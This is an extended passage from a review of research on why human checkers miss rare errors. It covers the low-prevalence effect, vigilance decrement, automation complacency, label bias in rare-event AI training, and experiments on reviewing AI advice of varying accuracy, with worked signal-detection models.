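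Wolfe and Van Wert's account has two thresholds, and both seem to change when targets are rare. The first, called the criterion, is how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target. The second is how long she searches before giving up, which corresponds to the checking time in Lijo's model. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies that found people look directly at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer. Someone who never looked at the target would not know there was anything to correct.

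### Radiologists and baggage screeners

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers mattered in radiology, because radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray and a 2003 laboratory study had found that prevalence did not significantly affect their accuracy. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's screening workload. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the fourteen radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers.

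The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, a difference small enough to be chance.

Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses there. But the laboratory readers also knew that no healthy woman would be called back because of their answers, and that alone could have lowered their criterion for calling a mammogram abnormal. Calculated d′ is about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a change of criterion may not fully explain the difference in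 misses. The 30% miss rate also overstates how often radiologists generally miss cancers, because an earlier radiologist had already read some of the planted mammograms as normal.

Airport screeners show the same pattern. In a study described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Wolfe and his colleagues gave screeners five sets of bag X-rays. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

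For *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 kinds of forbidden items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that how often each kind of error appears may matter more than the overall error rate. A reviewer who finds a wrong figure in one AI draft out of twenty, but almost never sees a draft that reverses the meaning of a source, could be good at catching wrong figures and poor at catching reversals.

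### What changes and what does not

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared performance when targets appeared in 1% to 30% of displays with performance when they appeared in about half. People's criterion for reporting a target was much stricter when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed, with a difference of 0.13 that could easily be chance. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, or between tasks with and without time limits.

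The shift is probably smaller than reported. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also include fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others did not report enough data. Some studies found no effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

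People who learn after every display whether they were right shift their criterion more than people who get no feedback, probably because they keep hearing that "no target" was correct. In some tasks, including spotting road hazards, the prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. When people sort single items into categories without feedback, their criterion can move the other way, and they begin to include borderline items they would previously have left out as examples of the category become rarer. But the prevalence effect can also occur without feedback, as it did for Fleck and Mitroff's participants.

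### Rarity and time on watch

People also detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this *vigilance decrement* in 1948, after studying why radar and sonar operators missed signals near the end of a shift. His participants watched a single hand move around a blank clock face in small equal steps for two hours and had to report occasional larger jumps. Detection fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from research of this kind.

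Researchers measure the decrement by comparing the beginning and end of a session at the same target rate, and the prevalence effect by comparing different target rates over the same length of time. The tasks usually differ too. Mackworth's jump was over in a moment, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss it, whereas in screening the image stays until the viewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Fleck and Mitroff had half their participants do the rare-target block first and half do it last, and the order made no systematic difference. But that block was five times as long as each of the others, so tiredness within it may have added some misses.

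Breaks and shorter sessions help against the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time. But a well-rested reviewer who expects errors to be rare will still need stronger evidence before she flags one. Both the decline and the stricter standard can appear in people who have only one task, whereas automation complacency typically involves competing tasks.

### When several people label the same rare cases

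If one checker misses half of the rare errors, adding more checkers seems an obvious fix. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* with people who label images to train AI systems. The labellers looked at images of white blood cells and had to say whether each cell was a "blast", an abnormal cell that is a sign of cancer.

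The researchers first reanalysed two experiments with 96 students, who were told what share of the cells in each block were blasts and received no feedback. As the share of images showing blasts rose from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, the students missed a smaller share of the blasts and raised more false alarms. When 10% of images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them. This is close to the 54% in the worked example above, although that example assumes a sensitivity of 2, which the students may not have had.

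Epping and colleagues then took the majority vote of seven students on each image. At most prevalences the vote produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single student. At 10%, however, it missed more blasts than the average student did, and at 90% it raised more false alarms. If labellers are independent and equally accurate, a majority vote is less accurate than a single labeller whenever each is right less than half the time. For example, if seven labellers each miss 20% of blasts, the majority misses about 3%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses 71%.

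This problem is specific to majority voting. If a single "blast" answer were enough to send an image for another look, more labellers could only reduce the misses, though they would also raise more false alarms. How much they would help depends on whether people miss the same images. *Errors in visual search* presents experiments in which people missed clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look could find them, but more of the misses on hard-to-see targets were systematic.

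For their own experiment, Epping and colleagues used DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants labelled images of which 20% showed blasts. A third of the images were test images with known answers, used to give participants feedback and rank them. For some participants 20% of these test images showed blasts, and for others 50% did. Half the participants answered yes or no, and the rest used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

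When 20% of the test images showed blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of normal cells, whichever way they answered. When 50% showed blasts, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Balanced feedback therefore mostly moved their criterion for calling a cell a blast. It is an easy way to reduce misses where those are the worse mistake, but the extra false alarms also do harm.

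The second remedy corrected the probabilities afterwards. The researchers converted each probability p into a new one, f, using

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

and chose α and β so that the new probabilities fitted the test images. When they did this for each person separately, in the group with 20% blasts in the test images, individual misses rose to about 60% and false alarms fell to about 3%. That is what signal detection theory would lead one to expect. If only one cell in five is a blast, a person with weak evidence should usually put the probability below one half, and so an accurate probability turns into a "no".

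Averaging the judgements of nine such people did not solve the problem. Nine people together have more evidence than any one of them, but their average stays close to the cautious individual judgements. In one example dataset, about 75% of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% really were blasts. Epping and colleagues therefore applied the same correction a second time, to the averages. Misses fell to around 9% of blasts (1.8% of all images), compared with 28% (5.6% of all images) for groups of nine who answered yes or no. False alarms stayed at about 3%.

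An AI model trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts in images it had not seen, so it had learned much of the labellers' bias. Among models trained on labels from the group whose test images contained 20% blasts, those trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts.

The correction requires several judgements of each image, as well as test images that resemble the real ones and have known answers. Both are common in commercial labelling but unusual when one person reads one AI draft. Epping and colleagues also tested only one task, and their participants were paid competitors who chose to take part.

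### Text and code

The evidence on rarity comes almost entirely from visual tasks. Caruso and colleagues' analysis covers letters, shapes, objects, baggage scans and medical images, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* adds driving hazards and moving displays. Errors in documents and programs are often different. For example, a fabricated citation can look exactly like a real one, so someone who only reads it has a d′ close to zero, and her criterion hardly matters. But looking up the citation settles the question, whereas a radiologist can't raise her sensitivity in the same way by looking at the same image for longer.

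When a reader can look things up, a flag means that an output deserves a closer check, and a false alarm wastes only the time of that check. The following figures use the times from Lijo's experiment, 3 minutes for a lookup and 600 for an escaped error, and assume that a lookup always settles whether the output is wrong. With a d′ of 2 and an error rate of 1%, the ideal reader looks up about 26% of the outputs and misses 9% of the errors, compared with 90% in the table. At an error rate of 0.1%, she looks up fewer than 4% of the outputs and misses 42% of the errors. An ideal reader therefore still misses a larger share of errors as they become rarer, but when lookups are quick, that share becomes large only at much lower error rates.

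If a more accurate AI leaves mostly subtle errors, those errors take longer to find and are harder to tell from correct output, which lowers d′. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 6% and d′ falls from 2 to 1. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the share of all outputs that are wrong and get past an ideal checker rises from 5.4% to 5.9%.

Lack of feedback has the opposite effect. People who approve AI drafts seldom learn which ones were wrong, and in the picture experiments the criterion shifted less when feedback was lacking. They may even behave like the people in the sorting tasks and begin to query harmless oddities as real errors become rarer. Biro and colleagues would have needed to give a second group of physicians the same four faulty drafts among a hundred sound ones to find out which way the criterion moves for AI-drafted messages.

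## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable machines

In the search experiments, people usually had one task and looked at every display. Someone who supervises a machine often has other work and has to decide when to look at the machine. Since the late 1980s, researchers have simulated this situation in the laboratory. A computer does part of a job and sometimes fails, and the researchers count how many failures people notice.

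### Constant and changing reliability

In an early experiment, a 1989 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, Thackray and Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display while a computer looked for possible conflicts between aircraft. The computer occasionally missed one. The researchers expected people who had the computer's help to be less alert, and to spot fewer of the conflicts it missed, than people who had no help, but the results did not support this.

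In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and correct any malfunction the computer missed. The computer caught 87.5% of malfunctions throughout for some participants and 56.25% for others. For a third group, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

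Participants whose computer varied in reliability noticed 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose computer's reliability stayed the same. The gap appeared after about twenty minutes. In a second experiment, where watching the engines was the only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. Having only one task may also explain Thackray and Touchstone's result, since their participants had only the traffic display to watch.

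The 1993 experiment shows that people with other work to do are poor at monitoring a machine whose reliability stays constant. People often cite it as proof of a slightly different claim, that we stop watching a machine once it is reliable. But the experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and the average reliability was about the same in both conditions. It also included a computer that missed 44% of malfunctions, which is not reliable by any ordinary standard.

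May and colleagues (1993) tested the effect of reliability. People noticed a larger share of the failures when the computer was less reliable, although even then they did worse than people who monitored the system without a computer. The lower detection rate with a more reliable computer does not mean that more malfunctions got through, because the computer also misses fewer of them. Out of every 16 malfunctions, a computer with 87.5% reliability misses two and one with 56.25% reliability misses seven. A person with the less reliable computer would have to notice five of those seven to let through as few malfunctions as someone who had the more reliable one and never looked at the gauges.

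### A single failure

Most machines that people supervise at work rarely fail, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure when the monitoring task was complex and when it came late in the session. The effect of time resembles the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they watch, but here there was only one signal to detect.

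*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) tested more realistic levels of reliability. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching a display for failures of an automated system. In one of the studies, the automation failed only once in three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, and with the most reliable systems it kept getting worse as they gained experience. People trusted the more reliable systems more, and those who trusted the automation more monitored it less well. Monitoring was also worse on more demanding displays. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) reported two studies with the same kind of flight task in a journal article.

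In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, people responded to a computer's alerts about simulated recordings of a baby's heart rate. Depending on the condition, the system had low reliability, had high reliability or made a single error. No participant in the single-error condition rejected the wrong alert.

An experiment with one failure per person measures only the share of people who notice a machine's first mistake, not how often people detect errors over many failures. That share could be low even among people who would watch carefully after the first mistake.

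### Attention and trust

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain these findings by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot attend fully to all of them. If the machine has been doing its part well, shifting attention to the tasks done by hand is sensible and usually has no bad consequences. People without competing tasks have less reason to shift attention, which fits the good detection in Parasuraman and colleagues' single-task experiment. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that experts are prone to complacency and that simple practice does not cure it.

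Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how people could come to check a machine less over time. Each time the machine is right, the user trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. If nothing goes wrong, checking less looks like the right decision, so she checks even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to have a much larger effect than one success.

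In one experiment, 88 engineering students monitored a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept the oxygen and pressure within limits until something broke. Then an alarm lit up and an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Participants could accept it or first check it by clicking on gauges, which each showed a reading for ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon as soon as it appeared. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis.

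The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one at the end of the session. Half the participants had also seen it make a mistake at the start. The table shows how many people in each group of 22 followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier mistake | One earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

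Overall, 20% of those who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Only eleven people made the mistake, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to follow the wrong one. This does not fit the idea that each success makes the next check less likely, or Bailey's finding that monitoring kept getting worse with experience. But 20 diagnoses in one session may be too few to show a slow change.

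People's trust in the aid, as they rated it, fell sharply after the early mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not fall back as their trust recovered. Throughout the session they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for people who had seen no mistake. Stated trust is therefore a poor guide to how carefully someone checks, at least after a failure.

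### Better routine work, worse failures

In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, Manzey and colleagues varied how much the aid did. Of 56 students, 14 diagnosed and managed all the faults by hand. The others used one of three aids. The first named the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the participant confirmed its diagnosis. Researchers call the amount of the job a machine does its *degree of automation*, which is separate from how often the machine is right.

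People using any of the aids diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly and reported less workload than people working by hand, who diagnosed 91% correctly. The most automated aid helped most. Its users settled on a correct repair in 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aids, even though all three gave the same diagnosis. They seem to have accepted the diagnosis faster because the aid also did the rest of the job.

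After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 people who had an aid followed that diagnosis. Only one of the 14 people working without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

Across all 19 faults, the aid was wrong once, or about 5% of the time. Its users caught more than half of those errors, so roughly 2% of their diagnoses were wrong. People working by hand were wrong about 9% of the time, so even someone who accepted every diagnosis from the aid without checking would have made fewer mistakes than they did. Like the general limit on escaped errors, this comparison ignores how much harm each mistake does.

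Manzey and colleagues found no consistent rise in the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis as the aid did more of the work, although they had expected one. The share was 43% with the aid that only diagnosed, 50% with the one that listed actions and 36% with the one that carried them out. Earlier studies had disagreed. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots on simulated icing in flight and found that wrong information harmed their performance more when the aid also recommended what to do. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people with the most automated aid checked its diagnoses for longer, but that aid always gave them a fixed time in which to object, so accepting quickly saved them no time.

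*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. On average, a higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine was working. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

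Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose it fails in a share q of cases, and that extra automation gains G in each routine case and loses L in each failure. The extra automation is worthwhile when (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L. At a failure rate of 10%, this holds as long as the loss in a failure is less than nine times the gain in a routine case. At 1%, the limit is 99 times. As a machine becomes more reliable, it is therefore reasonable to accept worse performance when it fails. The meta-analysis measured the direction of both effects, but the experiments it combined cannot be used to estimate L for a real job, because simulated failures, such as a capsule running short of oxygen, harmed nobody.

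### Is missing a failure complacency?

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports, defines complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant, according to MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021). Detection rates don't measure self-satisfaction. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that researchers had been inferring complacency from missed failures alone. Someone with several things to watch must leave each of them unwatched some of the time, so even a person who divides her attention as well as possible will miss some failures. A missed failure is evidence of complacency only if she looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

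Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malfunction shows on a gauge for ten seconds and then disappears, and that each glance at the gauge takes one second away from flying. A pilot who glances every ten seconds catches every malfunction. Each catch takes one minute of her attention if malfunctions come every ten minutes, and ten minutes if they come every hundred. If a catch is worth five minutes of attention to her, she should watch the gauge in the first case and ignore it in the second. She would then miss every malfunction on the more reliable machine without being complacent. This is the same checking threshold as before, with glances instead of minutes spent on a draft.

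The objection weakens the 1993 results but does not overturn them. The constant and changing conditions contained about the same mix of good and bad periods, so an ideal monitor who knew how reliable the computer was at each moment would have caught about the same share of failures in both. Participants caught 33% in the constant condition and 82% in the changing one, so at least one group was far from ideal. But Parasuraman and colleagues counted detections, not glances, so we cannot tell from their data whether people in the constant condition looked too rarely or people in the changing condition looked more often than was worthwhile.

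To answer Moray and Inagaki, researchers have to record what people looked at and compare it with what they should have looked at. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with the life-support simulation, and Manzey and colleagues used the same method. They worked out which gauges someone had to read to confirm each diagnosis, and recorded which ones each participant opened. Confirming most diagnoses required two to four readings.

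In the experiment with three aids, people opened 93.5% of the necessary gauges on average, and this did not fall over the two hours they worked with the aid. They did open fewer of the gauges that were useful but not necessary, which looks like learning to check efficiently. People also checked less when checking took more work. They opened 97.6% of the necessary gauges for the simplest faults, but completed only 91.1% of the steps for the hardest ones, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. Users of the most automated aid often skipped these interventions.

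By this standard, which requires a complete check, most people were only slightly complacent. But an ideal monitor in Moray and Inagaki's sense would sometimes skip part of a check that was not worth the time, so people who skipped the interventions on the hardest faults may have been making a reasonable choice. They were still not following instructions, because the researchers had told them to check every diagnosis.

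More seriously, a complete check often failed. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment, 11 had opened every gauge needed to show it was wrong. People who rejected the diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading once the numbers did not fit, while those who followed it spent the same time per reading as on correct diagnoses.

In the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary gauges. The other five had opened them, but four could not correctly report the readings. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was actually much lower. The fifth knew all the readings and followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 students who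 rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". The people who reported a normal flow may have glanced at the number without taking it in, or may have later filled in what they expected it to be, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Moray and Inagaki's argument does not justify either error, because an ideal monitor might decide that a gauge is not worth opening but would not open it and then ignore the reading. The numbers are small, but they come from people who passed the sampling test and still missed the failure.

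### From gauges to documents

In the flight simulations, people could miss a malfunction by looking away at the wrong moment. Looking away should matter much less when an AI works through documents one at a time, because each draft stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. This reasoning applies less to an AI agent that carries out a long series of actions while a person watches.

The life-support simulation is closer to the reviewer's job. The aid gave one answer at a time, and the participant decided whether to accept it. She had to click to see the evidence, much as a reviewer has to open a link to see a source. If anything, checking was easier than it usually is with an AI draft, because two to four readings settled most diagnoses and participants had spent hours learning what each reading meant. Their misses suggest that some reviewers will open a source without taking in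 what it contains, so an employer who records whether reviewers open the sources would overestimate how many errors they can catch.

People who check AI output also have competing tasks, though they don't have to do them all at once as participants in the simulations did. A lawyer with ten drafts reviews them one after another, but spending longer on one leaves less time for the others. In both settings, the more other work people have, the stronger their reason to check less.

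The findings about how people respond to failures may apply least to reviewing AI drafts. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so participants found out at once that something was wrong. Those who had seen an early mistake kept checking for the rest of the session. Reviewers of AI drafts seldom get such feedback, and one who catches an error may decide that her checking works and needs no change. The effect of one visible mistake in a two-hour session is also weak evidence of whether someone will still check carefully months later. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects develop over months or years in real work, and that their participants were engineering students in a laboratory.

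People do not always rely too much on an accurate machine when they judge separate items. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to classify products as good or faulty by the length of bars in a picture. The researchers set the difficulty so that people would be right about 80% of the time on their own. A coloured cue recommended an answer, and was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest.

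In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students with the better cue followed it too little. They trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves, although it was clearly more accurate, and feedback after each answer made them rely on it more and do better. Students with the worse cue followed it too much, and feedback did not change that. All the students saw the evidence on every trial at no extra effort, and half the products were faulty. Reviewing a long AI draft is harder because the evidence takes time to find and errors may be rare. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people's reliance matches accuracy, since they may rely too little or too much.

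## Experiments that vary the accuracy of AI advice

In most of the monitoring experiments, a machine watched gauges or diagnosed faults. When an AI instead gives advice on separate decisions, researchers can test more directly whether people put in less effort when the advice is better, and whether their decisions then become less accurate. Dell'Acqua's Harvard Business School working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, concludes that both happen, based on a mathematical model and an experiment with recruiters. Its evidence on effort is much stronger than its evidence on accuracy.

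### A model in which better advice leads to worse decisions

In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. Before she looks at anything, she thinks the candidate is good with probability p. An AI then gives the candidate a score y between 0 and 1. The scores of good candidates follow the density a × y^(a−1), and those of bad candidates follow a × (1 − y)^(a−1). The number a is the AI's precision. If a is 1, good and bad candidates get the same spread of scores, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores crowd towards 1 and bad candidates' scores towards 0. After seeing the score, the recruiter thinks the candidate is good with probability

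P = p × y^(a−1) / [p × y^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − y)^(a−1)]

A correct decision is worth 1 unit to her. She can spend C units of effort, where C is less than a half, to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. If she goes by the score instead, her chance of a mistake is the smaller of P and 1 − P. Examining the candidate is therefore worthwhile only when the score leaves enough doubt that P lies between C and 1 − C.

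The table shows the results when p is one half and C is 0.1. The last column adds the recruiter's effort to her loss from mistakes.

| Precision (a) | AI's accuracy alone | Candidates she doesn't examine | Wrong decisions | Her total loss per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.100 |
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 1.0% | 0.090 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% | 0.056 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% | 0.016 |
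| 10 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.03% | 0.001 |

With a useless AI, she examines everyone and makes no mistakes. As the AI improves, she examines fewer people and misses some of the AI's mistakes, until the AI makes so few that missing them no longer matters. Team accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI becomes more precise. In this example, it is lowest when the AI alone is right about 86% of the time.

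The recruiter gains from every improvement in the AI shown in the table, because she saves more effort than she loses in accuracy. Only someone who benefits from her accuracy without making the effort, such as an employer, could prefer the worse AI. The recruiter and the AI together never do worse than the AI alone, since she either follows the AI or finds the right answer.

That last result depends on the assumption that people who make an effort always find the truth. Dell'Acqua made it for simplicity and says that with less than perfect effort the curve would be J-shaped, meaning a very precise AI would leave the team better off than a useless one. His second theorem, that people who underestimate the AI make more accurate decisions, depends on the same assumption. In the model, distrusting the AI can only lead people to examine more, which never leads to a mistake. A real recruiter who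 distrusts a good AI may examine the candidate and still get it wrong.

The proof also assumes that a person with a useless AI always does the work, but she does so only if the prior, p, lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose only 5% of candidates are good and C is still 0.1. If the AI were useless, she would reject every candidate without looking and be right 95% of the time. If the AI's precision rises to 2, some candidates score high enough to make her unsure, and she examines about one in eight. The better AI therefore makes her work more and raises her accuracy to nearly 98%. Someone who reviews drafts from an accurate AI is in a similar position, because she starts out expecting each draft to be fine and may need a warning before she looks closely.

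### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelancing platform, at their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to pick out the candidates above a set level of mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew how each candidate had scored in mathematics.

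He assigned the recruiters at random to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The other three each had an AI with a different accuracy, right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and he told each group roughly how accurate its AI was. The first twelve applications were practice, with feedback after each. The results cover the remaining 32, which had no feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The times and accuracy figures below are his estimated effects added to the average of the group without AI.

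| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about eleven seconds less on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI, a large difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. They opened almost as many parts of each application, so they seem to have looked at the same information more quickly.

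But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI were the unusual group, spending one and a half times as long as those with no AI. This doesn't fit the model, in which people work hardest when they have no useful advice. Perhaps those recruiters spent the extra time deciding what to do when they disagreed with the AI, which happened in almost half the cases.

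The evidence that better advice lowered accuracy is thin. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the 75% and 85% AIs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer on a ten-point score that also counts recruiters' stated confidence, with confident right answers scoring highest and confident wrong answers lowest. That difference is 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.05 depending on which characteristics of the recruiters the analysis adjusts for. Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures, so he did not pick the second one after seeing the data. Still, the headline claim that recruiters did worse with the better AI depends on the measure that includes confidence.

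He also estimated that following the better AI's advice more often lowered the confidence-weighted score. But this estimate assumes that the AI's quality affects recruiters' accuracy only through how often they follow it, which can't be true when one AI gives better advice than the other.

The benefit of the AI seemed to depend on the recruiter's experience. Among recruiters who said they had considerable experience in hiring, the 75% AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, the 85% AI by 1.0, and the near-perfect AI by 10.9. Among the others, the gains were 0.4, 2.5, and 16.8 points. Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced people think more independently, which is useful when the AI is often wrong and harmful when it is always right. But only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis were less experienced, about twelve per arm, and most of these differences are within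 the margin of error.

Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may get the most from its people with a lower-quality AI. But by his own figures, accepting everything the better AI recommended would be better. A recruiter who did this with the AI that was 85% accurate would have been right 85% of the time, about ten points more often than either group with an imperfect AI, and would have done no work. Recruiters with that AI fell short of 85% because they overruled correct advice, not because they stopped paying attention. They disagreed with it in 26% of cases, and it was wrong in only 15%, so this must have happened in at least 11% of cases.

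### When people know how reliable the aid is

In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) asked 36 people to detect financial fraud, first alone and then with an aid that highlighted important sources of information. Some participants knew that the aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and the rest did not know its reliability. The researchers also recorded which sources people looked at.

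Only the people with the 100% reliable aid systematically followed it. Their median accuracy rose to 100%, and they took half as long and looked at half as many sources as before. In the other groups, the aid had no effect on most measures of where people looked, and people working with the aid were less accurate than the aid alone. The experiment therefore found a drop in effort only with the perfect aid, but with about nine people in each group, it could easily have missed a small drop at 90% reliability.

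Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed a nearly perfect AI only 85% of the time. They had read that it was right in "more than 99% of instances", and perhaps the remaining chance of error led them to sometimes trust their own judgement instead. The fraud aid also pointed to the relevant evidence, which may have made its suggestions easier to accept.

People use an AI less after watching it make mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them $0.50. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what the chance was worth to them. They bid $0.27 on average after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.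 Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

A person who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about the average payoff, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Actual bids were lower and changed much less. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so part of the gap may reflect doubts about their own ability. Some may also have disliked gambling. The experiment, published as an extended abstract at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, measured willingness to use a tool. Participants did not review its output, so the experiment cannot show whether people check a more reliable tool less.

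### Why a person with a good aid can do worse than the aid alone

A reviewer can change correct answers as well as wrong ones. The equation for escaped errors leaves this out, but it matters a great deal when the AI is accurate. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the AI's error rate is q, and the reviewer overrules a share s of its wrong answers and a share w of its correct ones. The error rate of the finished work is then

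q × (1 − s) + (1 − q) × w

This is lower than q only if

s / w > (1 − q) / q

If an AI is wrong 15% of the time, a reviewer has to be about six times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a correct one to fix as many answers as she spoils. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be 99 times as likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct answers. In 1,000 answers, she would fix 120 and spoil 17 with the first AI, but fix 8 and spoil about 20 with the second.

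| AI error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she introduces | Error rate of the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.96% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.98% | 2.2% |

She checks equally well in every row. But when the AI's error rate is below about 2.4%, she introduces more errors than she fixes, because there are so many more correct answers she can spoil. The finished work still improves as the AI does, but below that rate it is worse than the AI's own output.

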